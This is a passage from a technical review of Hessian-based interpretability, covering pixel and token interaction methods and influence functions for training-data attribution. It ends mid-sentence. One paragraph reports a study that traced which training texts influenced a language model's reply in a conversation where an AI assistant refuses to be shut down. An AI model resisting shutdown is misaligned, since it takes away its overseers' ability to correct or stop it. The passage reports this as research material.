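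3. Subtract the second change from the first. The result is D, and it equals the integral of the difference between the two slopes. That difference is itself the integral of the mixed derivative as x2 moves from x2′ to x2.

D therefore adds up the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle between baseline and input:

D = ∫∫ ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 (s, t) ds dt, with s from x1′ to x1 and t from x2′ to x2

For x1·x2 at (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the rectangle has area 6, so D is 6. This matches the synergy calculated earlier.

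The Hessian at the input predicts D correctly if the mixed derivative is constant over the rectangle. Otherwise the two can disagree badly, as these examples with a baseline of zero show:

| Function | Input | Hessian entry at the input × area | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | (2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| x1·x2·(2 − x1) | (2, 3) | −12 | 0 |
| 0.01·sin(10x1)·sin(10x2) | (π, π) | 9.9 | 0 |

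In the ReLU example, all the curvature lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1, which crosses the rectangle but doesn't pass through the input. D includes this bend without any smoothing. A function that has levelled off at the input causes the same kind of disagreement. In the third example, the two features reinforce each other near the baseline and counteract each other near the input. These effects cancel in D, so a D of zero doesn't prove that two features never interact. The last function has a tiny ripple with strong curvature but almost no effect on the output.

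With more than two features, D also depends on the values of the other features. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), D for the first two features is 1 if x3 is present and 0 if it is masked. The Hessian at the input corresponds to the case where x3 is present. Masking methods differ mainly in which settings of the other features they use.

### Growing sets of pixels from rows of the Hessian

*H-Sets*, which Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, uses the Hessian to find groups of interacting pixels:

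1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients and take the highest-scoring pixel in a region as the seed.
3. Replace ReLU with a smooth function and compute the seed's row of the class logit's Hessian with one Hessian–vector product.
4. Add every pixel whose entry in that row exceeds a threshold μ, normally 0.5.
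5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the pixels just added, until no more qualify or the set reaches its maximum size. The limit is 2,000 features for ImageNet and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
6. Start again in another region, until there are five sets.
7. Score each set using only first derivatives.

The paper's text describes SAM as favouring growth within a region. In the published algorithm, however, the regions only determine where the seeds are, so a set can spread beyond its region. The threshold also admits only positive entries. Two pixels that carry the same information tend to have a negative interaction, so the method would leave such a pair out.

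Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian only to detect interactions, because of saturation. Where the network is locally flat, second derivatives vanish, and a score based on them would understate the interaction. But saturation also affects detection, because a pair whose Hessian entry is close to zero never passes the threshold, and the scoring step can't recover it.

To score a set, the method draws random subsets of its pixels. For each subset, it takes the direction from a black image to the input, changing only the subset's pixels, and rescales this direction to length 1. It then averages the absolute slope of the logit in that direction along the path from the black image to the input, and sums these averages over the subsets.

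Mehrotra and colleagues call this total an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, or the synergy of a group. A dividend adds the values of some subsets and subtracts those of others, so that the effects of single features cancel. The formula here only adds, so those effects remain. The function x1 + x2 has no interaction, yet at (0.1, 0.1) its three non-empty subsets score 1, 1 and 1.41. Their sum of 3.41 also far exceeds the output's change of 0.2, although Mehrotra and colleagues state that it can't. The score therefore measures how sensitive the network is to a set of pixels, not how much the pixels interact.

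### How H-Sets performed, and what the Hessian contributed

The main test was ROAD, a deletion test that replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate from its neighbours, so that the altered image looks less artificial. The table gives the AOPC (higher is better) for 1,000 correctly classified images. The last two columns show ablations of H-Sets, one without the segmentation and one that keeps it but picks random seeds.

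| Data and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | No segmentation | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
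| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

H-Sets beat these three methods, as well as CASO and its first-order version, on every network. In a supplementary comparison, however, H-Sets scored well below DeepLIFT on ImageNet. DeepLIFT, a first-order method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, scored 0.43 with both VGG16 and DenseNet121.

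Segmentation's contribution differs between the datasets. On CUB, H-Sets without segmentation falls below Integrated Gradients for three of the four networks, so segmentation accounts for its entire lead on those networks. On ImageNet, removing segmentation lowers the H-Sets average only from 0.34 to 0.32, compared with 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, so most of that lead must come from something else.

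The choice of seeds matters more. Replacing the seeds from Integrated Gradients with random ones lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.27 on ImageNet and from 0.63 to 0.52 on CUB, so a considerable part of the result depends on a first-order method.

None of the ablations removes the Hessian. The closest one varies the threshold μ. On MobileNetV3, raising it from 0.1 to 0.8 left the ImageNet AOPC between 0.37 and 0.41 and hardly changed how sparse the maps were. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the threshold may have little effect because enough pixels pass even its highest value to fill every set to its limit. Smaller sets did no worse either, as the ImageNet score rose from 0.37 with 2,000 features per set to 0.42 with 250.

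A direct test would keep the same seeds and regions but fill each set with the pixels nearest the seed or the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores. Without such a comparison, the results support H-Sets as a whole but don't show that second derivatives improve it.

A second measure of faithfulness was inconclusive. It correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are set to baseline values. The H-Sets method came behind other methods on both DenseNets, although *H-Sets* reports that it consistently does best. Most of the correlations were below 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.1 or more.

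The method took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 8 to 14 for Archipelago, 10 to 21 for MoXI and at most 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. The method's running time grows with the number of sets, from 16 seconds for one set to 36 for nine with VGG16 on CUB.

### ArchDetect: two contexts for every pair

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which detects interactions using only second differences. Its detection step, ArchDetect, computes D for each pair of features twice, once with all the other features present and once with all of them masked. It divides each D by the sizes of the two features' changes, which approximates the mixed derivative when the changes are small. It then squares the two results and averages them.

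Many runs can be reused for several pairs, so 40 features need at most 1,642 runs. But the total still grows with the square of the number of features, and a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would need about 23 billion runs. For photographs, Tsang and colleagues therefore treat whole segments of the image as features.

The two contexts suit interactions that require many features at once. Suppose an output rises only if 20 features are all present. The second difference for two of them is nonzero only when the other 18 are present too. If each feature is present with probability ½, this happens in about one of every 262,000 random contexts, but in ArchDetect's first context the 18 are always present. In a test on four artificial functions of 40 features, ArchDetect ranked the true pairs perfectly. Neural Interaction Detection and two Shapley indices were perfect or nearly perfect on a function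 with simple products, but did no better than chance on the other three, which contained the kinds of interactions that ArchDetect's contexts suit. In Janizek and colleagues' tests on simulated data, Integrated Hessians beat ArchDetect, so each method has done best in its own developers' tests.

After detecting interacting pairs, Archipelago merges pairs that share a feature, so that the final groups don't overlap. It scores each group by the change in output when only that group is added to the baseline, f(group only) − f(neither), rather than by D. Tsang and colleagues argue that D shows whether features interact but is misleading as an explanation. For "bad" and "awful" in a negative film review, D is positive because the words' effects overlap, as in the Integrated Hessians example, but Archipelago's group score is negative, as a reader would expect.

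For a BERT sentiment model, these group scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of phrases, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. The comparison uses only each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores. It also measures how well scores match phrase sentiment, which D isn't designed to measure, so it is evidence about readability, not about which method finds real interactions.

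### Averaging over contexts: Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

The Shapley–Taylor index averages D over random orderings of the features. In each ordering, it treats the features that come before both members of the pair as present and masks the rest. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), D for a pair is 1 if the third feature comes first, which happens in a third of the orderings, so each pair scores ⅓. Single features score 0, and the scores sum to 1.

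These scores predict masked outputs poorly. If only two of the three features are present, the product is 0, but the score for their pair predicts ⅓. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar published in 2023, instead chooses the scores that best predict the masked outputs. Here it gives each pair ½ and each single feature −⅙. The prediction is then off by ⅙ when one or two features are present and exact otherwise. The squared errors over all eight masks total ⅙, half the total for Shapley–Taylor. However, each single feature gets a negative score although it has no effect alone.

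Computing either index requires listing every possible interaction up to the chosen size. With 1,000 features, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that benchmarks for such indices use at most 20 features.

### MoXI: adding one patch at a time

MoXI builds a single group of patches instead of listing interactions. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, start with no visible patches and repeatedly add the one that raises the network's confidence most. They show that this patch has the highest sum of its effect alone and its second difference with the group chosen so far.

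The second term prevents redundant choices. Suppose the output is the sum of the distinct numbers in a list, so 2, 2 and 1 give 3. Each 2 contributes 2 on its own but nothing once the other is present. Their second difference is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. After MoXI picks one 2, this cancels the other 2's individual effect, so it picks the 1 next.

Ranking all 196 patches of an image takes about 19,000 model runs, but MoXI stops as soon as the classification is correct, typically after six patches. On a small vision transformer, it took 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 18 seconds for sampled Shapley values.

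On 1,000 ImageNet images, the transformer reached 90% accuracy when shown only the 4% of each image chosen by MoXI, compared with 25% using Shapley values and 2% using Grad-CAM. Masking the 10% of patches chosen by a deletion version of MoXI reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM. These margins are large partly because MoXI selects patches by nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. On the ROAD test, which MoXI doesn't optimise for, its lead over other methods was much smaller, and on some networks it did worse than Integrated Gradients.

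MoXI's insertion groups often include background, such as the water around a duck, while its deletion groups mostly cover the object. A set of patches sufficient for a prediction can therefore differ from the set whose removal destroys it. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) applies patch interactions to object detectors because choosing patches by their individual Shapley values can miss helpful background.

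### SPEX and ProxySPEX: interactions among many tokens

For long texts, Kang and colleagues rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few interactions have a large effect on the output. Their method, SPEX, describes the masked outputs by Fourier coefficients, one for each possible set of features. With n features and S for the set that remains unmasked, the coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · ΣS (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

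For a pair, this is a quarter of D averaged over all contexts, or 1.5 for x1·x2. Computing every coefficient directly would take 2ⁿ runs, so SPEX searches for the large ones:

1. Set up eight switches and make the masking of each feature depend on a random combination of them. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masked texts.
2. Run the model on these texts and apply a Fourier transform to the outputs. This produces 256 sums, each of which mixes the coefficients of many sets. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
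3. Repeat with some features toggled in every mask. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the toggled features, so the pattern of signs over several repeats identifies the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used for noisy radio signals, chooses which features to toggle. For 1,000 features it needs about 50 repeats, where toggling them one at a time would need 1,000.
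4. Do all this with three different random combinations of switches. Use the coefficients already found to separate the sums that contained more than one.

For 1,000 features, SPEX needs roughly 38,000 runs in total, and it can recover interactions of up to about five features. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, measuring how much of the variation in the model's output under random masks an explanation could predict. On this measure, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that score features separately.

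In HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several articles, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary than Faith-Shap did. For one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much such agreement shows, because the annotators didn't indicate how the marked sentences combine. It also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets.

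*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold at equal faithfulness. It masks the text at random and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's output. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Their Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly, and about 200 of them are usually enough. On four datasets, the explanations were 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model's. Running time fell by less than the number of runs, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for CLIP.

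ProxySPEX works well if the subsets of large interactions also have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that for the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the subsets with one feature fewer were also among the largest. In simulations with only five-way coefficients, where this pattern was absent, the trees did poorly. A subset with a large coefficient may still have no effect of its own. For x1·x2, the coefficients of the pair, both single features and the empty set all have a magnitude of 1.5, although neither feature has any effect alone.

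### Choosing between the two

No experiment has compared the Hessian with these language-model methods on the same task, but the computation each needs can be estimated. For a text of 512 tokens, the 512 Hessian–vector products that cover all pairs take about as much computation as 3,000 to 8,000 forward passes. Computing D for every pair in a single context takes about 131,000 forward passes. ProxySPEX's settings correspond to 9,000 to 37,000, but its runs also reveal groups larger than pairs. Masked runs also need less memory than Hessian–vector products, and many can run at once.

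A Hessian describes interactions only between pairs of features. H-Sets and Archipelago build larger groups by joining overlapping pairs, which can group features that don't all interact together. For x1·x2 + x2·x3, both would group all three features, although the function has no three-way interaction. SPEX estimates the three-way coefficient and would find that it is zero.

Masking results depend on the baseline. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), D is 6 with a baseline of (0, 0) but 2 with a baseline of (1, 1), because the rectangle between the baseline and the input is smaller. The Hessian entry is 1 in both cases, though in a ReLU network Hessian results depend on the smoothing. A method that uses the Hessian can still depend on a baseline, as H-Sets does through its seeds and scores.

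The choice between second derivatives and masking often depends on access to the model. Masking needs only outputs, so it also works for models whose weights are secret. Kang and colleagues used SPEX on GPT-4o mini, which answered a changed version of the trolley problem wrongly 92% of the time. In this version, the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. They found a four-way interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version.

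Masking's main weakness is that it tests the model on inputs unlike its training data. SPEX and ProxySPEX remove about half the words in a typical run, so their faithfulness scores measure how well they predict the model's response to fragments. An interaction may then partly reflect how the model processes broken sentences. With images, a convolutional network needs some colour in place of a missing patch, and that colour can act as a feature. Sumiyasu and colleagues used a vision transformer, so they could omit patches from the input instead. The Hessian avoids large alterations, but for text the small changes it describes produce embeddings that correspond to no word.

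An analyst with access to the weights can use Hessian–vector products to find candidate pairs with little compute, then run the network four times per pair to test whether the interaction persists when the features are removed. This check would catch false alarms such as the ripple in the table above, but not pairs that the Hessian misses because the network is flat at the input.

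## Curvature in the weights: which training examples shaped a prediction

A prediction also depends on the examples the network learned from. Attributing a prediction to those examples requires the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the network's weights. This matrix, which early pruning methods also used, measures how strongly the training data constrain each combination of weights. Researchers can check these attributions by retraining the network on different data, which gives unusually direct evidence on whether more accurate curvature estimates make attributions more faithful.

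### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. They adapted the influence function, an older tool from statistics, which estimates the change from derivatives at the trained weights and so avoids retraining the model once for each example.

Let θ be the weights, J(θ) the average loss over n training examples, L(z, θ) the loss on training example z, and f(θ) the quantity to explain. Koh and Liang use the loss on a test input for f, but a logit works equally well.

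1. Add ε·L(z, θ) to the training objective. Setting ε to −1/n removes z.
2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J, so the weights move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
4. Apply the chain rule to find the rate at which f changes. This is the influence of z:

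influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the effect of removing z.

### What the inverse Hessian does

Without H⁻¹, the formula compares two gradients and gives a high score if training on z moves the weights in a direction that raises f. It doesn't account for how much moving the weights that way would increase the loss on the other training examples.

A model with two weights shows the difference. It predicts w1x1 + w2x2 and trains on 100 examples with the loss ½(prediction − label)². In 90 examples x is (1, 0), and in the other 10 it is (0, 1). Training sets w1 to the average label of the 90 and w2 to the average label of the 10, and H is diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.1. Example A is one of the 90 and example B is one of the 10. Each has a label one unit above its group's average. The prediction to explain is for the input (1, 1).

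| | A, one of 90 | B, one of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient product, without H⁻¹ | 1 | 1 |
| Influence | 1.11 | 10 |
| Estimated change if removed | −0.0111 | −0.100 |
| Actual change after retraining | −0.0112 | −0.111 |

The gradient product assigns the two examples equal importance. The influence function correctly assigns B about nine times as much influence, because only nine other examples constrain w2. It slightly underestimates the effect of removing B because it keeps the curvature fixed, whereas removing B lowers the curvature.

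Off-diagonal entries can reverse the sign of an influence. Suppose H has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, so the data constrain the sum of the weights much more tightly than their difference. With ∇f = (1, 0) and ∇L = (−0.5, −1), the gradient product −∇fᵀ∇L is 0.5, but the influence −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L is −0.83. The training example pulls both weights up, but w2 harder than w1. Because the difference can change more easily than the sum, w2 rises and w1 falls.

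Koh and Liang found such reversals in a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test 7 until they included H⁻¹, which showed that some were harmful. For a model of all ten digits, they removed the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on a test image, one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in loss.

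### Replacing the exact inverse

For a network with p weights and n training examples, computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The inverse may not exist, because large networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the training loss. Training also usually stops before reaching a minimum, so some eigenvalues of H may be negative.

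Most methods therefore replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix with respect to the weights, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The damping term λI adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue. In the example above, a λ of 0.1 lowers A's influence from 1.11 to 1.00 but halves B's, from 10 to 5. Damping has the most effect in the directions that the data constrain least. As λ increases, the influence becomes proportional to the plain gradient product.

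An analyst needs only the product H⁻¹∇f, and can reuse it for every training example. Koh and Liang computed it with LiSSA, which uses Hessian–vector products to add up the series v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …, with v = ∇f. The series converges to H⁻¹v if all eigenvalues of H are between 0 and 2. After ten terms, A's influence in the example is already 1.11, while B's has reached only 6.5 of its final 10. In large networks LiSSA can take thousands of steps. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows how to choose LiSSA's settings from the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

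Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) is much faster because it assumes a structure that is easy to invert. It treats each layer separately, which removes all curvature between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight between input i and output j is the product ai·sj, where a is the layer's input and s is the gradient passed back to its output. The layer's block of G contains averages of products of these gradients. K-FAC assumes that a and s are independent, so that it can average them separately:

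Gblock ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ssᵀ

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S multiplies each entry of A by the whole matrix S, and its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this factorization replaces a block of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million entries each.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and half the time a = 2 and s = 0, while the other half a = 0 and s = 2. The gradient a·s is always zero, so the true curvature is zero, but K-FAC estimates it as 2 · 2 = 4. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one from the actual gradients, which gives the correct value of zero here. In larger layers the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct those.

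*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts merely shared words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a passage from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave.

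These results are plausible, but Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the models to test them. They also searched only part of the training data and used only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, not those of the attention layers. On a small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that restricting EK-FAC to MLP layers lowered its accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

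### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares influence estimates with actual retraining:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually with half the examples in each.
2. Train the network on each subset, preferably several times with different random seeds, and average the output f for one test input.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influences of the examples in it.
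4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average it over many test inputs.

A linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking is unrelated to the true one. Averaging over seeds matters because random initialisation can change an output more than a few missing examples do. The LDS depends only on the ranking, so multiplying all the influences by ten wouldn't affect it. It also assumes that the effects of training examples add up. If two examples are duplicates, removing either may change little while removing both changes a lot, and adding two separate scores can't represent that.

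### Does better curvature improve the attributions?

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact weight Hessian. They trained MLPs with tanh activations on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 subsets and trained 50 networks on each, 5,000 in all. They calculated influences from the exact Hessian and from four increasingly rough approximations of it.

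More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix without curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences were larger in deeper networks and smaller after long training.

The next table shows the share of the total error that each of the four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC adds in an eight-layer network. The first figure in each cell is the step's share of the increase in matrix error, and the second is its share of the drop in LDS.

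| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4%, 72% | 3%, 19% | 0%, 5% |
| Removing curvature between layers | 7%, 13% | 13%, 26% | 8%, 47% |
| Single-layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30%, −2% | 27%, 30% | 51%, 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60%, 18% | 58%, 24% | 41%, 39% |

Matrix error is a poor guide to how much LDS drops. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix adds only 4% of the error but causes 72% of the drop in LDS. The switch discards the network's own curvature, which matters most early in training, while the network's errors are still large. Hong and colleagues blame K-FAC's eigenvalues for most of the matrix error and most of the loss in attribution quality, but in their tables the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the drop in LDS.

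The study is careful but small, and it doesn't cover convolutional networks or transformers. Hong and colleagues also ignored all eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude and didn't test other thresholds.

That threshold could matter, judging by the results in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with a few hundred more steps, using Gauss–Newton products that assume no special structure. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost all the settings tested, which included image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where ASTRA scored 0.6 with influences averaged over several trained copies, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Since both methods estimate the same formula with the same damping, the better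 inverse probably caused the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also restricted the calculation to high-curvature directions on two datasets of small images, and the LDS fell considerably. The inverse divides by the curvature, so low-curvature directions, like w2 in the example, have the greatest weight. Stopping an iterative method early mainly affects these directions and acts like additional damping.

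### Comparisons with simpler scores

Setting H to the identity matrix gives the plain gradient product, the basis of the popular method TracIn. Some earlier comparisons found that TracIn did better than influence functions computed with LiSSA. ASTRA beat TracIn in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that LiSSA did worse because it computed the inverse poorly.

The newest comparison gave more mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested whether influence scores find the sentences that taught a model a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They removed all the sentences they could identify as containing the pattern or fact, and retrained. They kept only the test cases that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, and counted how many of the ten most influential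 training sentences for each case were of the kind they had removed.

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and the gradient product was consistently weakest. The share of relevant sentences ranged from 30% for reflexives such as "himself" to 86% for sentences with "there are". For facts, TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did slightly better than K-FAC but reached only 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. A standard text search based on shared words found the reflexive sentences every time without using the model.

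Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues made little difference here. With the better of two damping values, an average of 56.1% of the sentences EK-FAC found were relevant, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC. The two tests measure different things, so this result doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. Here, a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" counts as irrelevant when the target is "the boy hurt himself", although it may well have helped the model learn the pattern.

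Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, did use the LDS. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and tested four methods on 50 texts:

| Method | Where it uses curvature | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | exactly, at every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | approximately, in a few stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | approximately, at the end of training | 0.26 |
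| TrackStar | approximately, at the end, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC gives every training example a weight and differentiates the final output with respect to these weights by backpropagating through the whole training run. Each update depends on a gradient, so differentiating the update involves the Hessian at that step. MAGIC therefore has exact curvature, but it also follows the actual training path, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages. The gap between 0.26 and 0.98 shows how much a formula based only on the model's final weights can miss.

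MAGIC predicts how one specific model would have changed, which *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes from predicting how a newly trained model would behave on average. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that its scores describe a single run and may not hold for another random seed. MAGIC also needs access to the training process, so if a model is published only as final weights, an analyst can use the method only on later fine-tuning.

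Some of the error in simpler scores may come from assuming the wrong optimiser rather than from ignoring curvature. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) measures how much each example contributes during a training run with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's updates. The correlation with the true contributions was about 0.11 for scores that assumed ordinary gradient descent and above 0.99 for scores that modelled Adam.

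Another alternative, from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), avoids computing the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and measuring how the training and test losses vary together. It matched the best classical influence functions. It still depends on curvature, because the samples spread furthest in the directions where the loss is flattest. If the loss is quadratic, the covariance of the samples is proportional to H⁻¹.

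### Fragility, and a different question

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on networks of different sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate in small convolutional networks but often wrong in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test image and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, it traced part of the problem to the design of the evaluation.

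Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence function describes a change from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- If the original training stopped early, the retrained network may also improve on examples that have nothing to do with the removal.
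- The formula assumes that the weights respond linearly to the removal.
- The inverse is approximate.

The differences in starting point, damping and early stopping accounted for most of the mismatch. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller. Koh and Liang's own check on a convolutional network avoided the difference in starting point because they continued training from the existing weights.

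Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer another question: how would the network change if it had to unlearn one example while keeping its other outputs, and its weights, close to what they are now? They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It minimises

(1/n) Σi D(new output i, old output i) + ε·L(z, θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θold‖²

where D measures how far the output for training example i has moved. Differentiating this objective at the current weights gives −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ), the damped formula from above. For this question, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the correct curvature and not an approximation.

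Many researchers have accepted this reinterpretation. Klochkov and Liu check their solver against the PBRF, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for group influences, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way around the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. But matching the PBRF shows only that a method computes what it is supposed to. It doesn't show what retraining would do, which is what someone deciding whether to delete a text from the training data wants to know. Grosse and colleagues, who tested their method against the PBRF, acknowledge that they didn't examine how well it captures the effects of training.

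Different tests probably explain why Bae and colleagues found only a small error for the inverse while ASTRA produced large gains. The effect of removing one example is tiny compared with the variation between training runs, so that variation hides errors in the curvature. The LDS removes half the data and averages over seeds, which makes those errors visible.

### Why these results don't carry over to input Hessians

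Influence functions use the inverse of the weight Hessian, so the directions with small eigenvalues matter most, and keeping only the leading eigenvectors discards them. This truncation can be a reasonable approximation for an input Hessian, because second-order methods for input features usually multiply by the Hessian itself, which gives large eigenvalues the most weight.

The weight Hessian is an average over the training set and is the same for every prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points out that the test input affects an influence only through the gradient ∇f. An input Hessian, by contrast, belongs to one input and can be very different at the next. For the ReLU network w2·ReLU(w1·x), the second derivative with respect to x is zero almost everywhere, but Hong and colleagues note that the mixed derivative with respect to w1 and w2 equals x whenever the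 neuron is on. A weight Hessian is therefore informative without smoothing.

Late in training, the Gauss–Newton matrix is a good substitute for the weight Hessian. But it is zero for the input Hessian of a logit, so substituting it there would remove every interaction. The finding that better curvature improves training-data attribution is therefore not evidence that adding an input Hessian improves a saliency map.

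## How curvature limits local explanations, and what faithfulness tests measure

An explanation based on derivatives at the input is accurate only where those derivatives stay roughly the same. When the input moves by δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so if curvature is high, a small change to the input can greatly alter a saliency map. Adding the Hessian keeps the explanation accurate farther from the input, but many faithfulness tests change the input too much for the effect to be predicted from the Hessian at the original input.

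### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

The gradient can change even if the output doesn't. For the function x1·x2, the inputs (2, 3) and (3, 2) both give 6. The step from the first to the second is δ = (1, −1), and multiplying it by the Hessian gives Hδ = (−1, 1), which is exactly the change in the gradient, from (3, 2) to (2, 3). A saliency map would therefore rank x1 first at (2, 3) and x2 first at (3, 2).

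In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in photographs. They took the explanation of one image as a target t and altered another image x by gradient descent to minimise

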